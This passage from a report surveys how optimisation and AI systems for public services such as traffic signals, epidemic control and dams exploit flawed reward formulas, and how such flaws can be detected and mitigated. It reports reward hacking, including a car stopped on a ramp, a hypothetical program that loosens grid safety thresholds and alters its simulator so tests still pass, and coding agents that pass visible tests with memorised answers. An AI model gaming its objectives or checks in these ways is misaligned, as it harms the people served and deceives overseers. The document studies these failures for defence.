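The plan that scores best on this formula gives all 90 seconds to cars. Its full score is 9.5, the lowest of any Pareto-efficient plan and worse than the result of leaving walkers out altogether. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that if some Pareto-efficient option is bad, there is a formula that rises with every concern and still leads to a result at least that bad. They don't estimate how often designers would write such a formula.

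A formula can also go wrong by rewarding a means as well as an end. Suppose a dam's operator gets five points for each day the reservoir is full and 100 points for irrigating the fields, after which the reservoir takes a year to refill. Each irrigation then gives up 1,825 points to earn 100, so the policy with the highest long-run average score never irrigates. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for a simple model, in which even a small reward for the means leads to severe misalignment.

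### Three remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three changes to their model help. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. If walkers always keep their ten seconds, moving from (50, 30, 10) to (40, 40, 10) raises the score that omits walkers and must raise the full score by the same amount.

Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, people look at the current state and include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*,

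$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is the gain in the full score per unit of the shared resource. At (40, 40, 10), a further second is worth twice as much to walkers as to cars or buses. A formula with room for only one group should therefore count walkers for now. The full score is sure to rise only near the current state, so the optimiser has to move slowly enough for people to update the formula in time. It must also never reduce an omitted attribute without using what this frees up. If it might simply waste green time, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off at once.

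Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. Each round optimises only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest fixed. Trading green time between cars and walkers turns (40, 40, 10) into (25, 40, 25), with a full score of 16.3. Trading between buses and walkers then gives (25, 32.5, 32.5), and further rounds approach the equal split. The proof that this works assumes, among other things, that each extra unit of an attribute is worth no more than the one before.

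Neth objects that the combined method requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on the full score, when people usually use a proxy because they can't measure these things. The objection is strong for attributes like community well-being but weaker for pedestrian waits, which a city could measure with sensors or a survey if it chose to pay for them.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

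The theorems apply to an optimiser that can get arbitrarily close to the best proxy score. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested learning programs of limited and varying ability for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy objective while doing badly on the intended one. In each test, they trained programs on a proxy with a deliberate error and scored them on both the proxy and the true reward.

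Two of the four simulators concern public services. One models motorway traffic at a junction where a ramp joins the main road and at a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two, then one. The program controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars, and the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. The true reward is higher when commutes are short and driving is gentle.

The second models an epidemic in a population based on Austin, Texas. Every day the program receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and tightens, relaxes or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The true reward balances health, economic and political harms. The remaining simulators are a video game in which a plane flies along a river and a model of a patient with type 1 diabetes whose insulin the program controls.

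Pan and colleagues sorted the errors into three types:

- *Wrong weights* (they call it misweighting): the proxy includes the right concerns but counts one too little or too much.
- *Wrong concept* (ontological misspecification): the proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- *Wrong scope*: the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or too short a period. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

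They then trained networks of different sizes, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator:

| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
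| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weights | No | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Diabetes | Medical risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

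Five of the nine proxies caused harm, and in four of those five the harm began suddenly. Proxies with wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases and those with wrong concepts in three of four, but nine examples are too few to rank the types of error.

The count also depends on how one measures ability. The video-game proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but when a program trained for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, more testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect.

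A wrong objective can also turn out to be harmless. The penalty for shooting was supposed to produce a "pacifist" pilot, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they earned points by surviving long enough to pass checkpoints. (Some programs found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it was perfectly safe.)

### The car that stops on the ramp

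In the best-known case, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commute time. Small networks let the self-driving car join the main road, which slightly slowed the cars behind it, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Far more cars were on the main road than on the ramp, so stopping it raised the average speed. It also raised the average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

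To see how both averages can rise, suppose ten cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go.

| | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges and all eleven drive at 20 m/s | 20.0 m/s | 50 s |
| The car stops and the other ten drive at 25 m/s | 22.7 m/s | 91 s after ten minutes, and rising |

The stopped car can lower the average speed only as much as one zero among eleven speeds can, but its commute time can grow without limit.

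The change was probably sudden partly because a car either joins the road or doesn't, with no intermediate behaviour that would gradually make the commute worse. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*, in which the behaviour becomes different in kind at some network size, the proxy score jumps and the true reward drops. Somebody who had tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would have expected further improvement.

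In the epidemic simulator, the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than small ones, before the public could see signs such as crowded intensive-care units. Intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions, which the proxy did include, both stayed low. Pan and colleagues still count the early tightening as harm because strict rules without a visible reason could cause unrest. Political cost is an omitted concern of the kind the first theorem describes, and the program accepted more of it in exchange for gains elsewhere.

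### Why a good correlation didn't help

These proxies might seem to have been obviously bad. But in most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, both early in training and, slightly less so, at the end. Of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, only the one with the stopped car had a negative correlation. Pairs with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking, so the measure does carry some information. (Other researchers have since built a definition of reward hacking on such correlations.)

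Part of the explanation is that Pan and colleagues calculated each correlation over 30 runs of one policy. It shows whether good runs on the proxy are also good runs on the true reward, and says little about what happens when the policy changes. Suppose two epidemic policies had these results:

| | Score without political cost | Political cost | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late restrictions, mild outbreak | −20 | 5 | −25 |
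| Late restrictions, severe outbreak | −60 | 8 | −68 |
| Early restrictions, mild outbreak | −15 | 20 | −35 |
| Early restrictions, severe outbreak | −50 | 25 | −75 |

A severe outbreak worsens both scores under either policy, so the scores rise and fall together. Neither policy determines how severe the outbreak is. Training on the proxy rewards changing from late to early restrictions, which improves the proxy score but worsens the full score, whether or not the outbreak is severe.

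A correlation also covers only the situations that have occurred so far. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. A program's objective gives the first three settings the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. The two objectives match in any record without a crash, but an optimiser that can choose any setting will choose the crash.

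### Does more ability mean more harm?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that optimising a wrong objective leads to catastrophe, at least eventually. Its example is a program that maintains the software of a power grid and scores well if there are few outages and the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The program could therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would leave the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A program acting at random would be unlikely to create this risk, because it would be unlikely to get any change to the code accepted.

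Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make a fixed, outcome-based objective safe for a highly capable optimiser. Limited optimisation of a suitable proxy still does better than none. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is implausible for two nearly identical days on a power grid. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, and they argue that the difficulty remains. They also note that most known reward hacking has been benign and that designers could usually fix the objective once they saw the problem.

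Some evidence from programming, however, suggests that stronger models exploit flawed objectives less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, each with tests the agents could see and hidden tests that combined the same features. All the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, though the gap never disappeared. The worst gap grew from 21 percentage points on small tasks to 100 on large ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers. But a weak model may also fail the hidden tests because it can't make the features work together, so part of the trend may reflect differences in skill rather than exploitation.

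The two results are compatible. A more capable system is better at both the intended task and finding loopholes, and the objective determines which effect is larger. In Zhao and colleagues' tasks, an honest solution would pass every visible test, so a capable agent had no need to cheat. On the ramp, letting the car merge could never produce as high an average speed as stopping it.

*SimHack* (2026) qualifies Pan and colleagues' warning that sudden shifts come without notice. It describes a way to predict, before training starts, when detectable reward hacking will begin. The method learns from reference runs, and its predictions carried over to different model sizes, learning rates and orders of training examples. It is meant for comparing the risk of different training plans, so it doesn't reproduce every detail of a real run. To use it, an operator would also need earlier runs in which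 somebody had recognised the hacking.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, some by exploiting a loophole and others by making a real discovery. It concludes that loopholes remain a problem in large modern models and that the problem can even get worse. The accounts confirm that it isn't confined to small networks in old simulators. But because people tend to remember and report surprises, the collection can't show how often they occur.

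### Whose true reward?

The evidence for traffic and epidemics in particular comes from a small set of simulators. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) both reuse them. The first also simulates human feedback by generating preferences from the true reward, because asking experts would have cost too much. Agreement between studies that share simulators is weaker evidence than the same result from a different city or traffic model would be.

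Pan and colleagues also introduced the errors deliberately, so their count of five harmful proxies out of nine is not an estimate of how often a transport department's formula would do harm. The department might make subtler mistakes, or it might catch the obvious ones before anyone trained a program on them.

For public services, the most important limit of these experiments is that each has a single true reward, which the researchers chose. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy was a measure of medical risk, and larger networks reduced that risk. The larger networks count as harmful because the true reward was the expected cost to a patient on a tight budget. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance could consider the proxy correct for the same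 treatment.

The same challenge applies to the invented ramp example. Ten drivers get home in 40 seconds instead of 50, while the eleventh driver's car is stopped and he or she never gets home. If those ten had written the true reward, stopping the eleventh car would count as a success.

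## How can a wrong objective be found before the system is switched on?

The average-speed formula for the ramp was wrong before anyone trained a network on it. Someone could have calculated the scores for a car that merges and a car that stops, and found that stopping scores higher. Such checks need only the formula, so a team can start with them. Other checks need written rules, a simulator or a trained policy, but they can find faults that are hard to see in the formula alone.

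### Checks on the formula

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks for reward formulas. They applied them to self-driving cars, but the same questions suit public infrastructure:

| Question about the formula | Possible fault in traffic control |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a method instead of a result? | Points for changing the lights often |
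| Does it rank two outcomes in an order that nearly everyone would reverse? | A ten-minute wait scores no worse than a short one |
| How much risk does it accept in return for a gain? | Shorter queues make up for a collision |
| Do trained policies show unwanted behaviour that it rewards? | A car stops on the ramp |
| Does it leave out a result that matters? | No term for pedestrians |
| Does it count one result twice? | Separate penalties for queues and for waiting time |
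| Did the designers tune it until one program behaved well? | Weights that suit only one simulator |
| Does the published description leave something out? | No mention of the discount factor |

Knox and colleagues treat the first four as tests that can reveal a definite fault, and the rest as warning signs. These signs are common. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their formulas by trial and error. Of the 44 traffic-signal papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, five use a reward made up of queue length and waiting time, which measure much the same thing.

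To compare outcomes, Knox and colleagues chose a pair on which people should agree: a car that crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. The paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, used this reward:

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000}$$

Each $\Delta$ is a change since the last step. The distance covered towards the goal is $d$, in metres, and the speed is $v$, in km/h. Collision damage $c$ runs from 0 to 1, $s$ is the share of the car on the pavement, and $o$ is the share in the opposite lane.

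Suppose the trip is one kilometre long, and the car reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway, entirely in the opposite lane. It gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for being in the opposite lane and 0.00002 for the crash. Its total is about 501, while a parked car scores 0. The crash penalty deducts only as many points as stopping a fiftieth of a millimetre sooner would, and it would have to exceed 501 points for staying parked to score higher. Of the nine formulas that Knox and colleagues could test in this way, seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

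The other two got the order right but accepted far too much risk. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives about −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying parked and 0.8 for a successful trip. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked score the same when

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.83$. The formula therefore favours driving as long as the car completes slightly more than five trips for every crash. An engineer could do the same calculation for a dam, to find how many floods a century its formula would accept in return for a given amount of hydropower, and show the town the answer.

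Comparing two waits also reveals a flaw in Poudel and colleagues' reward for the campus road. Its lower limit can give a ten-minute wait the same score as a 40-second one.

A *stress test* changes one detail of a situation and checks whether the score responds as it should. Zhang and colleagues' reward counts the people in a vehicle as delayed only while it moves at less than 5 km/h. A car covers 100 metres in about 7 seconds at 50 km/h and in 60 seconds at 6 km/h, but the penalty is zero in both cases. At 4 km/h it takes 90 seconds, and the driver counts as delayed the whole time. A controller could therefore improve its score by keeping traffic just above 5 km/h. The formula alone doesn't show whether a controller would learn to do this, so the team would have to check in a simulator.

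These checks take little effort and catch some glaring errors, but they cover only the outcomes that somebody thinks to compare. To test the ramp formula, a designer would first have had to imagine that a car might stop on the ramp and never leave.

### Rules that can't all hold

Constraints often come from different departments and may contradict each other in situations nobody considered. Engineers can search for such situations if they write the constraints in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or at the next step.

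A standard example is a pump in a mine, which both Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm*, and Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, use. The pump prevents flooding, but it could set off an explosion if it runs when there is methane in the mine. It has two rules:

$$\Box(h \rightarrow \bigcirc p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box(m \rightarrow \bigcirc \neg p)$$

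$h$ means that the water is high, $m$ that methane is present and $p$ that the pump is running. The box means "always", the circle "at the next step" and $\neg$ "not". The pump must run at the next step whenever the water is high, and must be off at the next step whenever methane is present. A further statement, about the mine itself, is that the water is no longer high once the pump has run for two steps.

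The pump can obey both rules for years if high water and methane never coincide. The conflict lies in the condition

$$\Diamond(h \wedge m),$$

which means that at some moment the water is high and methane is present. At the next step, one rule requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off.

A program can recognise a conflict condition by three tests: the rules can't all hold under it, the remaining rules can hold if the engineers drop any one, and it isn't simply the statement that the controller breaks at least one rule. Zhong and colleagues noticed that conflict conditions often resemble each other, so their program takes a candidate and changes one or two symbols at a time. In almost all of their 16 test cases, it found about ten times as many conditions as two earlier methods.

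Some of these conditions may be false alarms. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) argues that the three tests let through conditions with no clear meaning. In the mine example, the tests accept "at the first step there is methane and the pump then runs, or the water is high and the pump then stays off". This describes a controller breaking a rule, but the engineers need to know what would force it to break one.

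The real conflict has two simple repairs. The pump could run for high water only if there is no methane, which risks flooding, or stop for methane only if the water isn't high, which risks an explosion. Carvalho and colleagues' program can find both repairs by searching for small changes to the rules that remove the conflict, but logic can't settle which risk is worse. Across their test cases, the program's best versions produced three of the eight repairs that people had written by hand.

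People who can't read the formulas should still have a say in that choice. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a program that uses a language model to turn a conflict into a scenario in words and suggest two repairs.

Similar checks can cover a whole city, at least in simulation. *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities* (2021) uses a simulated New York with ten services, including traffic, air pollution and noise control. When a service requests an action, a simulator predicts its effects and a monitor compares them with the city's requirements. The system approves the request only if it predicts no violation. An earlier version, *SaSTL* (2019), shows the city manager the trade-offs between a few options if none meets every requirement.

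The specifications Zhong and colleagues tested are small, with 21 symbols for the mine pump and 415 for the largest. A more basic limit is that these methods look for contradictions between rules. A weighted sum has none, so they would not flag a formula that gives pedestrians a weight of zero.

### Results for each group

To notice that a formula ignores pedestrians, a team has to simulate the service and measure how long they wait. Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, show how much an average can hide. They simulated five intersections in Esslingen, Germany, and tuned the controllers to minimise average delay alone. One controller followed the principles of SCOOT and SCATS, a similar system from Sydney:

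| Delay in seconds | Standard controller | Version that counts waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 127 | 114 |
| Longest, averaged over 20 runs | 878 | 852 |
| Median for drivers from the main road | 115 | 98 |
| Median for drivers from side roads | 138 | 129 |

With the standard controller, the average driver lost about two minutes and the unluckiest lost almost fifteen. Riehl and colleagues then changed the controller so that a busy road gets less extra green time if drivers on the opposing roads have waited long. Both groups gained, but the main road gained more, and the gap between the medians grew from 22 to 31 seconds. In a separate table of averages, the gap shrinks from 6 seconds to less than 2, but delays rise for both groups, which doesn't fit the main results. A team should therefore choose its measures of fairness before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick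 whichever measure looks better.

Splitting the results by group also shows who waits longer when the total delay is kept low. In the off-peak Melbourne simulation, pedestrians waited an average of 77 seconds under Zhang and colleagues' controller and 46 seconds under a rival, but the rival raised the average delay per vehicle from 98 seconds to 156 and had a higher total delay. Neither result proves that an objective is wrong, but a council that sees both can check whether the balance is what it intended.

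An average can also hide harm that is confined to one time or place. The Melbourne green wave made pedestrians wait much longer only in the morning school period, so a daily average would have hidden most of the harm. Similarly, if four districts have the same number of trips, and new signal timings save six seconds per trip in three of them but add ten seconds in the fourth, the city's average still improves by two seconds.

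The team should also record results that the formula leaves out. On the ramp, that would have meant measuring commute time as well as speed. On the campus road, it would mean measuring the fuel vehicles use when they stop and start.

More measurements bring more false alarms. If a team tests 40 combinations of group, district and hour at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look worse by chance even if nothing has changed. Running the simulation again with new random traffic would show which problems persist.

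A simulation can't show harm to people who aren't in it. Riehl and colleagues simulated cars, motorcycles, trucks and buses, but they report delays only for vehicles. They note that their measures also leave out drivers' social background and the purpose of their trips, and that demand followed a fixed profile, which meant that long waits couldn't deter anyone from travelling.

### Comparison with a trusted policy

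After training a policy, the team can compare it with a *reference policy* that people have already checked and found acceptable. If the two often choose different actions in the same situation, the team should examine the new policy more closely.

Pan and colleagues built a set of tests for this method, called Polynomaly, from their traffic and epidemic simulators. The reference in each test is a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true reward. The detector runs the new policy, five times in traffic and 32 times in the epidemic. At regular steps, it compares the new policy's probabilities for each action, $P(a)$, with those that the reference would have in the same state, $Q(a)$. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

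$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

when there is a fixed list of actions. It is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose that on a given day the new policy tightens epidemic restrictions with a probability of 80% and keeps them with 20%. The reference tightens with 20%, keeps with 60% and relaxes with 20%. The distance is then about 0.25.

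The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both policies with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$J(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

The detector combines the distances from all the steps into one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

To grade the detectors, one of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of other policies. They left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier. The percentages below are the chance that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

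| Task and type of error | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Ramp, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Ramp, wrong concept | 23 (7) | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 13 (6) | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task (the 60% in the last row is 59.5% before rounding). On the epidemic task, one detector did slightly worse than guessing and another scored 88%. A team without labels could not have known which to trust. The range may have done better because the harmful policies differed from the reference mainly in a few early decisions, which an average over 200 days would dilute. But the samples are tiny. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make only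 42 pairs, so one pair changes the score by more than two percentage points.

A policy's distance from the reference also doesn't measure harm. A much better policy may be far from the reference, and a policy with the same fault as the reference will be close to it. If a city uses its old vehicle-only signal timings as the reference, a new controller that neglects pedestrians in the same way will pass.

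False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than in these tests, where about half of the policies were problematic. If only five of a transport department's 100 candidate policies were problematic, a detector that caught four of them and wrongly flagged a fifth of the acceptable ones would raise 23 alarms, 19 of them false. Staff might soon stop investigating the alarms.

### Newer detectors

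Much of the recent work on detecting reward hacking concerns language models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether detectors could find when hacking began in six training runs. Monitors that followed a fixed procedure missed it entirely in three of the six. Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, often recognised the hacking but placed its start too early or too late. An early alarm might lead a team to abandon a good training run, and a late one might come after the policy has settled into the bad behaviour.

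*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one program to exploit a learned reward and another, the auditor, to spot the exploits. A program that looks for loopholes would also be useful for traffic lights, because it might find outcomes that designers don't think of. The auditor would be harder to transfer, because it works from the internal signals of the neural network that computes the reward, and a traffic reward is usually a short formula with no such signals.

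*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) deals with the problem of labels by planting loopholes in text games, so that a program can check whether a model uses them. A city could do the same in a traffic simulator, for example by adding a sensor that stops counting cars under certain conditions. This would test whether the city's detector works at all, though a detector that finds planted loopholes may still miss accidental ones. These three studies tested language models on text, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a detector would fail on a road network or a dam.

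### When there is no agreed true reward

A false alarm is an alarm about an acceptable policy, so people have to decide which policies are acceptable before they can count false alarms. In Polynomaly, the true reward was the criterion. In the invented ramp example, the same alarm would be false for ten drivers and correct for the eleventh.

Measures that score the formula itself often have the same problem. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, list four earlier ones, three of which need a known true reward. Their own measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient, needs only a stakeholder's ranking of some outcomes. If there are no ties, it is

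$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is now the number of pairs that the formula and the stakeholder rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number that they rank in opposite orders. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means that the rankings are exactly reversed.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. The participants compared two formulas at a time and picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. But the task was a toy world of 16 squares with food and water. The ranking came from a single simulated expert whose preferences were the task's own performance measure, so the test did have a true reward. Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work.

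An operator could calculate the score separately for each stakeholder. At the invented dam, the sum of the three parties' scores ranks the plans A, B, C, and the product ranks them B, C, A:

| Stakeholder | Own ranking | Agreement with the sum | Agreement with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | A, B, C | 1 | −0.33 |
| Town | B, C, A | −0.33 | 1 |
| Fishery | A, C, B | 0.33 | −1 |

No formula can score 1 with all three parties, because their rankings differ. Averaging the scores would require weights for the parties, which are part of what they disagree about. A low score can therefore occur without a mistake, but the operator can use it to decide whom to consult before choosing a formula. If the operator plans to use the product, the party to consult is the fishery, which ranks every pair of plans in the opposite order.

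## What can be done when the objective is known to be incomplete?

A team may know that its formula leaves something out without knowing what to add. Perhaps a check turned up an odd result whose cause nobody can find, or the parties are still arguing about one term when the service has to start. The team can make the system cautious in unfamiliar situations, keep it close to a policy that people already accept, correct the formula using people's judgements, or set hard limits on the worst results.

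### Treating the formula as evidence

Designers write a formula with certain situations in mind, and it is most reliable in those. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written formula as evidence about what the designers wanted, and not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the situations where they test them:

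$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ stands for the written weights and $w^*$ for the intended ones. The symbol $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average results the written weights produce in the tests, such as the number of cars waiting, and $\beta$ for how good the designers are at choosing weights. A program can use Bayes' rule to calculate, from the written weights, a probability for each possible set of intended weights.

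Suppose engineers wrote and tested a formula for controlling a junction's traffic signals before the city had trams. The formula has no term for trams, but adding a large one would not have changed the signals' behaviour in the tests, so its absence is no evidence that the city wants trams to wait. Once a tram line opens, a controller that follows the formula literally will hold trams whenever that helps cars, while one that uses inverse reward design will remain uncertain about how much a tram counts.

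The controller also needs a rule for acting on that uncertainty. Averaging over the possible weights wouldn't make it cautious, because the result is the same as using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the plan $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w}\; w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ is the plan's results and $w$ ranges over a sample of plausible weights. They tested this on a simulated robot that had learned to cross dirt and grass and then came upon lava, which its designers had forgotten. The cautious robot avoided the lava, even without a sensor made to detect it. It did worse when software first sorted the terrain into the known types.

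The worst-case rule has a technical trap. Suppose ten cars and one tram are waiting, and the next green light can serve only the cars or only the tram:

| Way of scoring | Choice | If trams count for nothing | If a tram counts as 40 cars | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for what gets through | Cars | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Tram | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Penalty for what waits | Cars | 0 | −40 | −40 |
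| | Tram | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Both ways of scoring express the same preferences, but the worst-case rule serves the cars under one and the tram under the other. Designers therefore have to choose a common point of comparison. If they use the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Inaction is a poor default for a dam, which may overflow if its gates don't move during a storm. In the lava experiments, comparing plans with the average results from training worked best.

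Caution can also make a system miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect that asking the designers follow-up questions will be key.

The method infers what one designer meant, so it doesn't directly apply when several parties want different things. If a team put each party's objective on the list of plausible ones, the worst-case rule would become the worst-off rule, and at the invented dam it would select plan C. That may be a defensible choice, but the team would have made a decision about fairness while thinking it was handling uncertainty.

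### Discounting rewards that people disagree about

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes this confusion easy to see, because the method deliberately combines the two. It scores each action as

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the action's estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between several networks that estimate it, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between people who rate it. The other letters are weights. In a simulated grid with three traps that paid points without serving the goal, visits to the traps fell by 93.6% compared with a standard program. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha explains that the program was giving up the traps' points, as intended. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so it may seldom have done that either.

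The formula doesn't work with negative scores. Most traffic rewards are penalties, and dividing −40 by 2 gives −20, so more uncertainty would make a bad action look better. A team would first have to shift all its scores above zero.

Disagreement between stakeholders causes a more basic problem. Singha used three simulated raters. Suppose the dam's three parties replace them, with $\lambda\beta = 0.1$ and no disagreement between the networks. Plan C then scores highest, at 37.8, compared with 21.7 for B and 11.4 for A, because the parties' scores are closest together under C. If the farmers' score under C rose from 45 to 100 and nobody else's changed, C's score would drop to 15.5 and the rule would select B. Disagreement is a good reason for doubt when it comes from raters' mistakes, but these parties disagree because they want different things, and the discount leads the operator to reject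 an improvement that harms nobody.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Pan and colleagues found that a proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still lead to harm once a program optimises it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this observation into a definition. A proxy $\tilde R$ is *r-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{ref},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{ref},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0.$$

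$J(\pi_{ref},R)$ is the average reward under the reference policy and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. The *occupancy* $\mu_{ref}$ measures how often the reference policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The correlation therefore has to hold only in the situations the reference policy reaches and for the actions it takes there. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less true reward than the reference policy.

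The definition fits the car that stops on the ramp. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so in ordinary traffic a higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes. The correlation no longer held once the program produced traffic unlike that of human drivers.

A program that stays near the reference policy keeps some protection. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{ref},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{ref},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

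provided that the new policy does nothing the reference policy never does. The left side is the true improvement. The right side is the improvement on the proxy minus a penalty for distance, and $\chi^2$ measures the distance between the two policies' occupancies:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{ref}(s,a)}-1.$$

Suppose a car blocks the ramp 1% of the time under the reference policy. If a new policy raises this to 2% and changes nothing else, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01. If the new policy raises it to 50% instead, $\chi^2$ is about 24. With a correlation of 0.8, the 2% policy has to beat the reference by 0.06 standard deviations on the proxy before the theorem guarantees any true improvement, and the 50% policy has to beat it by almost three.

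Developers training chatbots usually compare the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. This can miss gradual drift. Releasing 2% less water than usual from a dam each day is a small change in action, but after a wet month the reservoir may be full. Laidlaw and colleagues found this problem in the diabetes simulator, where slightly smaller doses of insulin led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee a true improvement.

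Their program maximises the proxy minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A second network estimates the distance by learning to tell the two policies' situations apart. The median true rewards over five training runs were:

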